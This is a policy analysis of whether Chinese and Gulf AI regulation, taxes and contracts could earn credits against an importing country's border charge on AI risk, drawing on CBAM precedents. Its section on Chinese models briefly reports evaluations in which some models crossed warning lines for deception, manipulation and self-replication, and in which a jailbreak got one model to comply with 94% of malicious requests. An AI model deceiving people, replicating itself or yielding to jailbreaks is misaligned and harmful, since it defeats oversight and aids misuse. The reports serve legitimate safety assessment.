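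Official guidance in China increasingly discusses severe risks. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published by the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards (TC260), acknowledged that open-source models could help criminals. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered this a significant development, but was unsatisfied with the proposed remedy of better assessing how security flaws spread from these models. TC260 has since published version 3.0. In September 2026, China's AI regulator also flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks, according to the headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. MIRI, an American research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, collects similar statements by Chinese leaders, including Xi Jinping, in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. The guidance and statements make future rules on severe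 risks more likely, but they do not bind developers.

The Chinese work closest to what an importer would want is voluntary. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which reached version 2.0 in July 2026. It resembles the safety frameworks of Western developers. The laboratory used the first version to test models from several countries in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. For each danger, a "yellow line" is an early warning and a "red line" marks a risk that should stop development or release.

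No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later updated the tests for more capable models and for agents. An importer could reasonably accept such tests as equivalent to its own. But Chinese law does not require a developer to run them, or to stop if its model crosses a red line.

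### Tests of Chinese models

If China's rules greatly reduced severe risk, models on the Chinese market should be hard to misuse. The evidence on this is mixed and partly out of date. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, compared with 8% for American models.

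CAISI ran the downloadable version of the model on its own computers, so it did not test any filters on DeepSeek's app. DeepSeek could therefore have met Chinese requirements with filters on its app that a foreign user of the downloaded model would never encounter. The American government competes with China in AI, which is a reason to want other evaluations as well.

A state-affiliated Chinese think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested had insufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Concordia AI runs its own monitoring platform, which covers Chinese and foreign models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.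 These trends suggest that a filing approved a year ago is poor evidence about the risk from a developer's current model. They don't show that Chinese law is failing, because the platform includes foreign models.

None of these tests measures the effect of the law. To measure that, an importer would have to test a model for severe risks before and after its developer prepared it for filing, and compare the results. If Chinese regulators have such results, they have not made them widely available.

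### Checks and enforcement

China partly passes the test of independent checking. Provincial and national officials do not work for the developers, and Article 19 lets them inspect a service and demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms. This is stronger outside checking than California requires. But a company can file its own assessment. Officials announce which services passed but not their scores or how many applications they rejected, so a foreign importer cannot tell how demanding the checks are.

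Given the pace of filing, it also seems unlikely that each service received a thorough evaluation for biological or loss-of-control risks. CCTV reports that 133 services completed filing in September and October 2026, about two a day. Provincial offices share the work, and many of these services are probably small, but such an evaluation can take specialists weeks.

There is less doubt that the government is willing to punish companies. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the Cyberspace Administration acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. In 2024 a district office in Chongqing made an AI writing website suspend its text generation for 15 days after it produced prohibited content. The 2023 measures set no fines of their own, but the amended Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about 1.4 million dollars)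 for the most serious violations. Fines under other laws can be far larger, such as the roughly 8 billion yuan that the ride-hailing company Didi had to pay in 2022 for breaking data rules.

The Chinese state can also intervene in company ownership. In spring 2026 it blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes AI agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal, according to PolicyCN. A government with this power could surely stop the release of a dangerous model. But the known enforcement cases concern content, data and foreign ownership, and there appears to be no public case of Chinese regulators penalising a developer for failing to control a catastrophic risk.

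### China's case for a credit

China could argue that its regime has an advantage over those of the EU and California, neither of which makes a developer wait for official approval before release. In China the regulator can withhold approval, and a company that launches a public chatbot without it risks suspension. When a danger could be irreversible, stopping a release is better than imposing a fine afterwards. An importer that accepts other countries' methods if the results are comparable, as the World Trade Organization required in the shrimp dispute, could hardly refuse to consider China's.

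China could also object that the EU AI Act largely leaves out models sold only outside the EU. The objection is fair, and an importer should refuse to credit the EU's rules for such a model too. But when a developer sells the same model at home and abroad, the EU's duties on severe risk apply to the model itself, so foreign customers also benefit from a European developer's risk assessment and its protection against theft. China's filing applies to a service for the Chinese public, and a company can export the model without much of what the filing requires.

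The advantage of prior approval also depends on what officials look for. If they do not test whether a model helps with biological weapons, they will approve one that does. China could answer that its officials run such tests without announcing them. An importing country should let China show this, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, but should not assume it.

There is some Chinese interest in sharing evaluation results. TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called on the group to anticipate the most serious risks early and to explore international recognition of evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. If the group wrote tests for severe risks into a mandatory standard, much of the case against a credit would disappear.

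For now, China passes the checklist's first test and partly passes the fourth. It also enforces its rules, though not visibly against severe risks. It fails the coverage test for exports and mostly fails the test on severe risks. The failure on severe risks matters more, because an importer could partly make up for the coverage gap by inspecting the exported model. But if the rules barely address the harm that the border charge prices, the importer would find little to credit when it inspects the model.

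### The likely credit under each method

Suppose the importer charges 200 million dollars on a Chinese model's compute and credits 2 million for each unit of risk that safeguards remove. To prepare for filing, the developer spent 12 million on content tests and labels, and 3 million on training the model to refuse to help with cyberattacks and weapons. The refusals remove 10 of the model's 100 units of risk. The developer keeps the refusals in the exported version, although Chinese law does not require this. All sums in the table are in millions of dollars.

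| Method | Credit | Due at the border | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | 0 | 200 | China has no AI risk tax |
| Compliance cost | 0 | 200 | The law requires none of the spending for exports |
| Shadow price | 0 | 200 | The law sets no level of severe risk, so there is no last required unit to price |
| Residual risk | 20 | 180 | The exported model has 10 fewer units of risk |
| Graded recognition of the regime | 0 | 200 | The rules exclude exports and barely address severe risks |

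A credit based on compliance cost would depend on how strict the importer is. An importer that ignored the gap in coverage could credit 3 million, or 15 million if it also counted the content tests. Counting those tests would reward China for political censorship, which does nothing for the importer's safety.

The 20 million for residual risk is a credit for the developer's safeguards, and another Chinese company that removed them before exporting would get nothing. With the fourfold error described earlier, the amount could be anywhere from 5 million to 80 million.

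A Chinese risk tax or permit scheme would change the first row, but free permits, like most of those in China's carbon market, would earn no credit.

Graded recognition, which credits a regime separately for each type of danger, could change more quickly. Suppose China extended its filing requirement to exported services, tested whether models help with cyberattacks, and could block those that failed. An importer could then give the 25 million dollar credit from the earlier cyberattack example, but nothing for biological weapons or loss of control until China's rules covered those dangers too.

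A comprehensive AI law could go further. Concordia AI reports that a senior Chinese legal scholar wants the central government to have the power to pause the development or deployment of AI systems that pose existential risks. A law with that power would cover models inside companies, which the 2023 measures leave out. But Concordia AI also reports that scholars at Nanjing University have proposed a short law of principles that would leave the details to later regulations. An importer could not credit such a law until those regulations were issued.

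In the meantime, a Chinese developer could ask for a credit of its own by accepting independent inspections. But China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval, and an importer's inspectors might count as such a body. The importer can test the exported service from abroad without permission, and those tests might be enough for the 10 units in the example. Inspectors would probably need Beijing's consent to check how the company protects its model from theft, or what it does with more powerful models it has not released.

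## Would the Gulf states' rules earn a credit?

An importer would probably give the Gulf states no credit for their laws, because none of them appears to make AI developers control severe risks. China has binding rules that mostly address other harms, while the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have almost no binding rules written for AI. The Gulf is still a harder case than its laws suggest, because American companies own many of the models that run there or soon will, and contracts and US export controls may serve some of the purposes of a safety law.

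### Laws, charters and drafts

The UAE has no dedicated AI law in force, according to the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates*. However, general laws on personal data and cybercrime bind developers, and a 2018 law allows temporary licences for experimental technology. Dubai's financial free zone has its own regulation on AI systems that process personal data. The national AI charter of June 2024 sets out principles but is not legally binding.

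In June 2026 the UAE government created a federal authority for AI and data under Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI. The authority can propose legislation and write AI standards, but it enforces those standards only on federal bodies, according to *محمد بن راشد يعتمد إنشاء الهيئة الاتحادية للذكاء الاصطناعي والبيانات* (2026) in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. It also absorbs the office meant to enforce the 2021 data protection law, an office that the law firm HSF Kramer describes as not yet established.

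Al Bayan's June round-up of recent Emirati legislation, *الإمارات.. تشريعات وقرارات استباقية ترسخ نموذجاً متقدماً لإدارة التحولات* (2026), describes new duties on social media platforms to verify ages and keep out children under 15, but no safety duties for AI developers. In the October column *الإمارات تكتب قانون المستقبل*, Al Tunaiji (2026) was still urging the country to build a legal system for AI.

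Saudi Arabia has no AI law either and has announced no plan to pass one, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) publishes a lot of guidance, which binds companies only where another law requires them to follow it. In July 2026 SDAIA launched a National AI Risk Management Framework, which Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) describes as a guide and national reference. The framework gives agencies and companies a common method for identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring risks, according to Elshaeri's *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework* (2026). That could help a company that already wants to manage its risks, but an importer could not assume that anyone has to use the framework.

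The title of Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026) can mislead, because the "legal framework" is the statute of a research centre in Riyadh and puts no duties on developers.

Qatar's central bank has issued binding AI rules for financial institutions, according to *Middle East AI Regulations*, a guide by the compliance company Modulos. Rules on how banks use AI would earn no credit against a charge for catastrophic risk.

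The table applies the equivalence checklist to the two larger countries.

| Test | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Binds by law | Only general laws, such as those on data and cybercrime | Only general laws, such as those on data and cybersecurity |
| Covers exported and internal models | No AI safety duties for either | No AI safety duties for either |
| Addresses severe risks | Barely; the cybercrime law punishes some misuse | Barely; cybersecurity controls may make theft harder |
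| Independently checked | The new authority oversees federal bodies, not developers | Regulators check data protection and cybersecurity, not dangerous capabilities |
| Enforced | No AI safety duties to enforce | No AI safety duties to enforce |

The Saudi cybersecurity controls are the best candidate for a credit. CMS reports that they apply to AI systems inside regulated organisations and that the cybersecurity authority checks compliance. If they covered the data centre holding an exported model, they could reduce the risk of theft of the model, and an importer could credit them for that risk alone.

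### American models in Gulf data centres

The Gulf's largest AI projects serve foreign developers. Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, involves OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank, Cisco and the Emirati company G42. If OpenAI trained a model in Texas and used the Abu Dhabi site to answer requests from customers in the importing country, the exporter would be American even though the building and electricity were Emirati.

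An importer that credited each country for what its rules achieved would mainly credit American law in this case, because California's SB 53 would still bind the developer. The UAE could earn credit only for its part of the chain, such as keeping intruders away from the servers, and only if its law required such protection.

Two of the Gulf's own companies may become American. In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which controls exports of sensitive technology, relaxed its rules for the UAE so that G42 and its cloud-computing subsidiary Core42 can receive advanced AI chips without a licence. They will lose this exemption if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 10 April 2027, according to the text quoted in Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control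 Restrictions on UAE* gives the expiry date as 6 April.

If G42 became a US company, an importer might buy an Emirati model from a US seller with Emirati owners, servers and engineers. The change would not make the model any safer. It would affect the credit only if it brought G42 under a binding safety law, and SB 53's main duties would apply only if G42's models and revenue exceeded that law's thresholds.

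### Data centres under foreign law

Saudi Arabia has considered letting a foreign country's law apply inside some of its data centres, which Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) calls "data embassies". Its communications regulator published the proposal, the draft Global AI Hub Law, on 14 April 2025.

Saudi Arabia's draft AI hub law would allow three kinds of hub. A foreign government would be the sole operator of a Private Hub, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). A company would run an Extended Hub under an agreement between the two governments. In a Virtual Hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would host customers' content under the law of a designated foreign state. Bahrain has had a similar law since 2018, which applies a foreign customer's home law to data the customer stores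 in Bahrain.

The consultation on the Saudi draft closed in May 2025, and CMS reports that the draft has not been enacted. It would not have regulated AI models anyway; O'Connell notes in *KSA* that it mentions AI only in its title. An importer should give Saudi Arabia no credit for it. If the idea returned, the importer would have to decide whose regime applied inside a hub.

The foreign state's AI rules may not cover a model in the hub, even though its law governs there. Putting a data centre in Riyadh under French law, for example, would not extend the EU AI Act to a model sold only in Asia. Choosing American law might add nothing either, because SB 53 is a Californian law with no federal counterpart, and a Californian developer would have to obey it anyway. A law that protects the data stored in a building also does not necessarily regulate how developers train models there.

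The hub might also go uninspected. Saudi officials might have no right to enter it, and the foreign regulator might have the right but never send anyone. Shipping has long had a similar problem. A ship follows the law of the country where its owner registers it, and some owners choose countries that rarely inspect their ships. Other countries responded by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports.

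An importer could credit the foreign state's rules once that state's regulator had confirmed that the rules covered the model and that the regulator's inspectors could enter the hub. Without both confirmations, the safer course would be to treat the hub as having no AI safety regime. The importer could still test the model that reaches its own customers, as port officials inspect a ship.

### Contracts and chip controls in place of law

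The United States has influenced the Gulf's data centres more than any local AI rule has, because the data centres depend on American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements.

The July 2026 rule weakened this lever in the UAE. Emirati government agencies, G42 and Core42 no longer need licences for these chips, and neither do American firms operating there, including Amazon and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The US government cannot attach licence conditions to shipments that need no licence, though it can still threaten to remove G42 from the approved list. The rule cites Emirati commitments to protect sensitive American technology, according to Morgan Lewis'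 *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). But *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds it unclear what the United States got in return. The rule does not cover Saudi Arabia, where buyers presumably still need licences.

American policy can also tighten again. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that increases scrutiny of chip sales to third-party data centres abroad, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule restricts sales in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for sales in five more. An importer that relied on American chip controls would have to revise its credit whenever Washington changed them.

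These controls mainly address diversion and theft, which deserve different treatment at the border. Diversion means that the chips, or remote access to them, reach somebody the United States wants to exclude, such as the Chinese military. Preventing diversion may keep a dangerous model from being built elsewhere, but it does not make the model that G42 or OpenAI sells any safer. The border charge applies to the model being sold, so the importing country should give no credit for preventing diversion.

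Preventing theft deserves some credit. A thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards and run it without supervision, so better locks and network security reduce the risk from the exported model.

Protection against unsafe models is much weaker. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes that licence requirements based on the buyer's identity or intended use of the goods still apply to approved companies. These restrict exports to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, among others. They could stop a supplier from selling chips to a laboratory that it knew was designing a pathogen, but they do not require a developer to test whether its chatbot would help someone design one or whether an agent might escape human control.

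Microsoft's agreement with G42 may go further. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and both companies promised to comply with American and international laws on trade, security, "responsible AI" and business integrity. They negotiated a detailed assurance agreement covering these promises in consultation with the US and Emirati governments, and Microsoft has said it could enforce the promises through arbitration in London. But a promise to obey laws on responsible AI adds little where no such law addresses severe risks. The agreement could contain stricter duties, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, but the companies have not published the full text.

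A contract can bind a company more tightly than a weak law. Losing a partner like Microsoft would hurt G42 far more than a fine under SB 53. But an importing country is not a party to the contract, so Microsoft and G42 can change the terms without telling it. Microsoft may also prefer to overlook a breach, because it owns part of G42 and does business with it.

An importer could get around this by asking the developer to make the same promises to it directly. The importer would need to see the whole text, add tests for severe risks, and have the right to send an auditor. The promises would also have to remain in force if the United States dropped its own conditions. The company would then earn a credit, but the UAE's laws still would not.

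### Who owns the developers

The Gulf states could also try to earn a credit by taxing AI risk, which neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia appears to do now. But if Saudi Arabia taxed the AI company Humain, nearly all the money would move from one part of the state to another. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched Humain in 2025 as a wholly owned company. PIF later agreed preliminary terms for the oil company Aramco to take a minority stake, but the state also owns most of Aramco.

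G42 has more varied owners. They include the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Private shareholders would bear part of a tax on G42. Suppose the state owned 60% of a company and taxed it $64 million. If dividends fell by the same amount, the state would lose $38.4 million in dividends and collect $64 million in tax. The other owners would lose $25.6 million, giving them a reason to press the managers to reduce the tax.

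State and company are often hard to tell apart. According to Skadden, the American chip rule approves Emirati government agencies but not state-owned corporations. MGX, a state-backed investment firm in Abu Dhabi, is not on the approved list, but the Commerce Department will "favorably review" chip applications that involve it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). An importer looking for hidden refunds would have to trace money through state-linked companies as well as the treasury.

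### Cheap power and capital as a refund

Saudi Arabia already offers AI companies much of what a government could use to return a tax. Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) lists these incentives in its headline, and Arab News' *PIF accelerates Saudi Arabia’s global AI leadership through strategic investments and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the PIF is investing in AI infrastructure. Such incentives are not improper, and most governments that want data centres offer some, but they would complicate a credit.

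Suppose a Gulf state copies the importer's risk tax of 160,000 dollars per unit of training compute. A state-owned developer uses 400 units to train a model and sells it only to the importing country. The developer pays 64 million dollars at home, which matches the border charge, so on paper it owes nothing more.

A state fund also lends the developer 600 million dollars for a year at four percentage points below a private lender's rate, which saves it 24 million dollars. The developer uses 400 million kilowatt-hours of electricity at 5 cents each, while other local factories pay 7 cents and factories in the importing country pay 9. The table shows what the developer would owe, depending on how much of this support the importer counted as a refund.

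| What the importer counts as a refund | Refund ($ million) | Credit ($ million) | Due at the border ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither favour, since neither is calculated from the tax | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| The cheap loan | 24 | 40 | 24 |
| The loan, and power priced below what local factories pay | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| The loan, and power priced below what the importer's factories pay | 40 | 24 | 40 |

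The American test, which counts only subsidies calculated from the tax, would miss both favours, and a government that knew the test could easily design around it. Comparing power prices with those in the importing country would count too much as a subsidy, because the Gulf has plenty of sun and gas, and its cheap power may simply reflect low costs. The third row seems the most defensible because it counts only what the developer gets and other local companies do not, which makes the credit 32 million.

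Even that can be unfair, because the state might have offered the loan and the power discount years before it considered a risk tax. They would then be industrial policy rather than a refund. The importer would also have to count any tax breaks its own developers get for their data centres.

The power discount deserves more suspicion than its size suggests because it grows with use. If each unit of compute takes a million kilowatt-hours, a discount of 2 cents per kilowatt-hour is worth $20,000 per unit and cancels an eighth of the tax on every additional unit. The loan returns more money but does not change the cost of training a larger model, unless the fund lends more to developers that use more compute.

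### The verdict on the Gulf

The best argument for a credit is that Gulf governments can act quickly. They have few large developers to watch and own much of the industry, so they could probably stop an unsafe model within hours, while a Californian official would have to go to court. Their data centres may also be better guarded than many elsewhere, because the United States has insisted on it. An importer that looked only at statutes would miss both advantages.

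But the power to stop a model is useful only if someone looks for danger and is willing to act on it. SDAIA writes Saudi Arabia's AI guidance and also developed ALLaM, the Arabic language model that Humain took over. In the UAE, the national security adviser chairs the leading AI company. Officials in both countries may well be careful, but no known rule requires them to test for severe risks or show outsiders the results, so an importer cannot grant a credit for the power alone.

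The likely credit for Gulf law is therefore zero for a local model. Suppose the charge is again 200 million dollars, with a credit of 2 million for each unit of risk removed, and the security measures promised in a contract for an Abu Dhabi data centre remove 4 units of theft risk. The developer would owe the full 200 million if those promises stayed in a private contract. If it made the same promises to the importer and passed an inspection, it would get a credit of 8 million and owe 192 million.

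The sums may be much smaller in practice. Falcon 180B, which an Abu Dhabi government institute released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. At 160,000 dollars per 10^24 operations, the whole charge would be about 600,000 dollars. Falcon is also open-weight, so a company that downloaded it would owe no border charge. Credits will matter more if G42 and Humain use their new chips to train much larger models and sell access to them.

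An American model hosted in the Gulf could earn a larger credit, but nearly all of it would come from rules and safeguards in the United States. Suppose SB 53 makes the developer remove 15 units of risk, which earns a credit of 30 million and leaves a charge of 170 million. The developer then puts a copy of the model in Abu Dhabi. The copy gives thieves another building to attack, which adds 5 units of risk, and the contractual security there removes 4 of them. The importer should not credit the developer 8 million for that security, because the model is now one unit more dangerous than before. The credit should fall to 28 million, which raises the charge to 172 million.

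## Would a credit lead other countries to adopt real safety rules?

A credit gives foreign governments a good financial reason to tax AI risk but a much weaker one to write safety rules. Experience with CBAM suggests that governments do respond to such incentives, though mostly in richer countries, and that many of the carbon prices they introduce cost producers little.

In the earlier example, the importer's risk tax on a developer's model came to 64 million dollars. A quarter of the developer's sales are in the importing country, so the border charge is 16 million. If its home government taxes those sales at the same rate, the credit cancels the charge and the developer pays the same 16 million to its home treasury instead. Tsai makes this argument about CBAM in *What the EU's carbon market is costing American industry*, estimating that it will cost American exporters more than a billion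 dollars by 2028, money that a domestic carbon price would have kept in the United States.

The exporting country may even collect the money from foreigners. Patnaik, Wiley and Schrag (2026) note in *A Voluntary Export Fee (VEF) on Pollution*, a Brookings proposal, that most economic studies find that companies in the country imposing a tariff bear its cost. If AI developers can raise their prices by the full charge, customers in the importing country pay the 16 million, and with the credit that money goes to the exporting country's treasury.

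But a home tax is free for developers only on sales that already face a border charge. An importer that followed the EU's rule would credit only taxes that also apply to other sales. The home government would then have to tax the whole model. At the importer's rate it would collect 64 million, of which 48 million is a new cost to the developer. As long as the home rate is no higher than the importer's:

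new cost to the developer = home tax × (1 − share of sales that face a creditable border charge)

Each dollar of home tax costs this developer 75 cents. If only 5% of its sales faced a border charge, the cost would be 95 cents. *Recognizing Third-Country Carbon Prices Under the European CBAM* (Fischer and Mehling, 2026) reports that other countries commonly export only 1% to 6% of their output of CBAM-covered goods to the EU. But an AI developer in a small country might sell nearly everything abroad, so its government would have a stronger incentive, especially if several large markets charged for AI risk.

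### Why the money favours taxes over standards

A safety standard raises no revenue for the government that sets it. Suppose an importing country charges $200 million on a model's compute, and the developer sells only to that country. The model starts with 100 units of risk, and a standard in the developer's home country would remove 40 of them at a cost of $40 million. The importing country credits only safeguards that the home country's law requires. All sums in the table are in millions of dollars.

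| Home policy | Cost of safeguards | Paid to home government | Paid to importer | Developer's total | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Compute tax at the importer's rate | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Standard, if the importer credits only taxes | 40 | 0 | 200 | 240 | 60 |
| Standard, if the importer credits risk removed | 40 | 0 | 120 | 160 | 60 |
| Standard plus a tax, both credited | 40 | 120 | 0 | 160 | 60 |

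If the importer credits only taxes, the credit would steer other governments away from safety rules, even where rules would work better. A government that copies the compute tax collects 200 million and leaves the model as dangerous as before, while one that passes the standard gets nothing and makes its developer pay 40 million more.

Crediting the risk removed makes the standard worthwhile for the developer, which might then lobby for it. The exporting country's government can also tax the remaining risk and collect 120 million, which is 80 million less than the compute tax alone would raise. Together, the treasury and the developer are 40 million worse off because of the cost of the safeguards, and many of the people the safeguards protect live in other countries. The importer could withhold part of the credit for a tax until the exporting country also had binding safety rules, although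 developers would pay twice in the meantime.

### What governments did after the EU announced CBAM

The number of carbon taxes and trading schemes outside the EU rose from 32 in 2019, when the EU first announced CBAM, to 57 in August 2025, according to Fischer and Mehling. They estimate that CBAM directly covers at most 0.6% of the world's emissions, while new schemes in five emerging economies and the expansion of China's market could cover another 12.5%. Several governments named CBAM as a main reason for acting, but most of the large countries also had other reasons.

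| Country | Step | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for emissions trading | It is a candidate for EU membership, which would require it to join the EU's carbon market |
| India | Created a legal basis for carbon trading in 2022 and adopted a scheme in 2023 | It had set energy-saving targets for heavy industry since 2012, and companies had traded certificates under them since 2017 |
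| China | Added steel, cement and aluminium to its national market in 2025 | It had planned to include heavy industry before the EU proposed CBAM |
| Brazil | Passed a law creating a carbon market in December 2024 | A 2009 climate law had already foreseen one |

*Carbon pricing beyond borders* (Bahí, Fuchs and Reverdy, 2026) is the best attempt to separate CBAM's effect from these other causes. It covers 163 countries from 2014 to 2025 and compares those that sell more of the covered goods to the EU with those that sell less. It finds that one percentage point more exposure to CBAM raises the probability of adopting a carbon price by about 2 percent. The effect is modest for most countries. Even if "2 percent" means 2 percentage points, a country with five points more exposure would be only 10 points more likely to adopt one. Exposed countries may also differ in other ways, since many are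 neighbours of the EU with close political ties to it.

Projections are more optimistic. *How the EU's carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026), from the German climate research institute PIK, describes a study that names Canada, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea as likely to adopt carbon pricing in response to the EU's import charge. The world would then avoid 73% more emissions than if the EU acted alone. However, South Korea has had a carbon market since 2015, so its incentive would be to raise its existing carbon price.

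The incentive is also growing, because the December 2026 deal to extend CBAM would raise the annual value of the imports it covers from 111 billion to 265 billion euros, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026).

The United States is the most discouraging case for AI because many of the largest developers are based there. Patnaik and colleagues estimate the CBAM charge on US exports at $300 million to $400 million a year, yet they consider a national carbon price politically infeasible for now. The charge is tiny relative to the US economy, and Congress has rejected carbon pricing many times.

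CBAM gives no credit for standards, so it cannot show how governments respond to one. Data protection offers some evidence. South Korea's talks with the EU on data transfers stalled because the Korean privacy regulator lacked independence and enforcement powers. Korea strengthened the regulator in 2020, and the European Commission recognised Korea's data protection regime in December 2021. Mexico similarly improved its aviation regulator after the American downgrade described earlier. Both governments acted to gain market access, with no prospect of tax revenue. But both already had regulators. A partial credit is also harder to see than a fixed benefit such as free data transfers or new air routes.

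### Letting exporters pay the difference at home

Some proposals would let an exporting country keep the revenue without adopting the importer's full price. Patnaik and colleagues propose a voluntary fee in which a US exporter would declare its emissions to the American government and pay it an amount equal to the CBAM price. The European importer would then deduct that payment from its own bill. The money could go into a fund for cleaner manufacturing, open only to companies that had paid.

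The fee is voluntary because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exported articles. Patnaik and colleagues think few people would have both the right and a reason to challenge it in court. They compare it with the Trump administration's deal to take a share of AI chip sales to China, which they consider a clear export tax. The deal has still survived because the chipmakers prefer it to the earlier restrictions.

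They concede that everything depends on the EU accepting the fee, and that the fund might count as a rebate. They wrote before the EU issued its final rules. As Haas describes them, those rules seem to exclude the fee because it doesn't bind producers or cover goods sold at home. An AI version should be refused too, because it would move 16 million dollars from one treasury to another without giving the developer any new reason to make its models safer.

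Fischer and Mehling would instead build on a carbon price that already binds everybody. They describe three ways for exporters to pay more at home. A government could set a high price, give producers free allowances, and then charge them for the allowances that correspond to their exports. Exporters could buy carbon credits on top of what their home law requires. They could also overpay their carbon tax or buy more allowances than they need.

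The first method is easy to adapt to AI. In the earlier example, the home tax exempted 300 of a model's 400 units of compute. The developer paid 16 million dollars at home and 12 million at the border, or 28 million in total. If the home government withdraws the exemption for the exported quarter, the developer pays 16 million on that quarter and 12 million on the rest, all at home. The total is still 28 million, but the home government now collects the 12 million that would have gone abroad.

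Fischer and Mehling rate this method best for spreading carbon pricing and think buying extra credits would help least. They also favour making the extra payments compulsory, because the EU could then recognise them more easily as part of a binding scheme. They asked the Commission to clarify that charging exporters more does not count as prohibited discrimination.

The remaining exemption is a larger concern for AI than for carbon. A tonne of carbon emitted for the home market at a low carbon price does no more damage than one emitted for export, but a developer's most dangerous model may be one it does not sell. The importer should accept such an arrangement only if the home country also controls the models that stay there.

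### Taxes on exports and rules on paper

Fischer and Mehling explain why a carbon price on exports alone would defeat CBAM's purpose. A foreign factory that pays the price on 5% of its output has much lower average costs than a European one that pays it on everything, so it can still expand at the European factory's expense. An export-only price would also cost foreign governments so little that they would lose interest in broader carbon pricing. An AI tax on exports alone would similarly protect a developer's profits on every model it doesn't export, including those it develops for internal use.

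A government can also tax everything on paper but collect little. Fischer and Mehling find that many emerging economies have low carbon prices and give away so many allowances that the average price is close to zero, so the count of 57 schemes is a poor measure of what producers pay.

India's carbon credit scheme, in which companies earn credits by cutting emissions below a baseline, shows how hard it can be to tell a price from a rule. Shukla and Shandilya (2026), in *Carbon Credits, Not Carbon Prices*, doubted that the EU would recognise the scheme, but the EU listed it in November. Even so, a company that exactly meets its target has no credits to buy, so it has no payment to deduct from the EU's border charge.

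A third possibility is that the government returns the money for an apparently good cause. Sandbag (2026) warned the European Commission about governments that put carbon revenue back into the companies that paid it. The May draft of the EU's rules subtracted ordinary refunds but, according to Fischer and Mehling, made an exception for subsidies that help a producer cut its emissions. A similar exception for AI would let a government collect 16 million dollars from a developer and return it as a grant for safety research, which would amount to a refund if the developer would have done the research anyway.

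Safety rules that exist only on paper are harder to detect than taxes that exist only on paper, because there are no payment records to check. The importing country would have to rely on the checklist's tests of whether the rules are independently checked and enforced, and on its own tests of the exported model.

### Credits as diplomatic favours

An importer may waive the charge for a country with weak rules because it wants something else from that country. The EU promised the United States flexibility over CBAM in their 2025 trade deal, and that promise was unrelated to any American plan to price carbon. Patnaik and colleagues hope the flexibility could include accepting the voluntary fee.

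Granting relief as a favour in trade negotiations weakens every country's incentive to adopt safety rules. If a government can negotiate the same 16 million dollar relief for its developers, it has no need to pass a law that costs them 48 million more. Other exporters will then ask for the same treatment. EU legislators seem aware of the danger. Moreschi and Medinilla report in *CBAM turns inward* that the revision of CBAM explicitly limits exemptions through trade agreements, which they note also leaves developing countries with no room to negotiate. A country that imports AI services could write the same limits into its law, although a later parliament could remove them.

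### Retaliation

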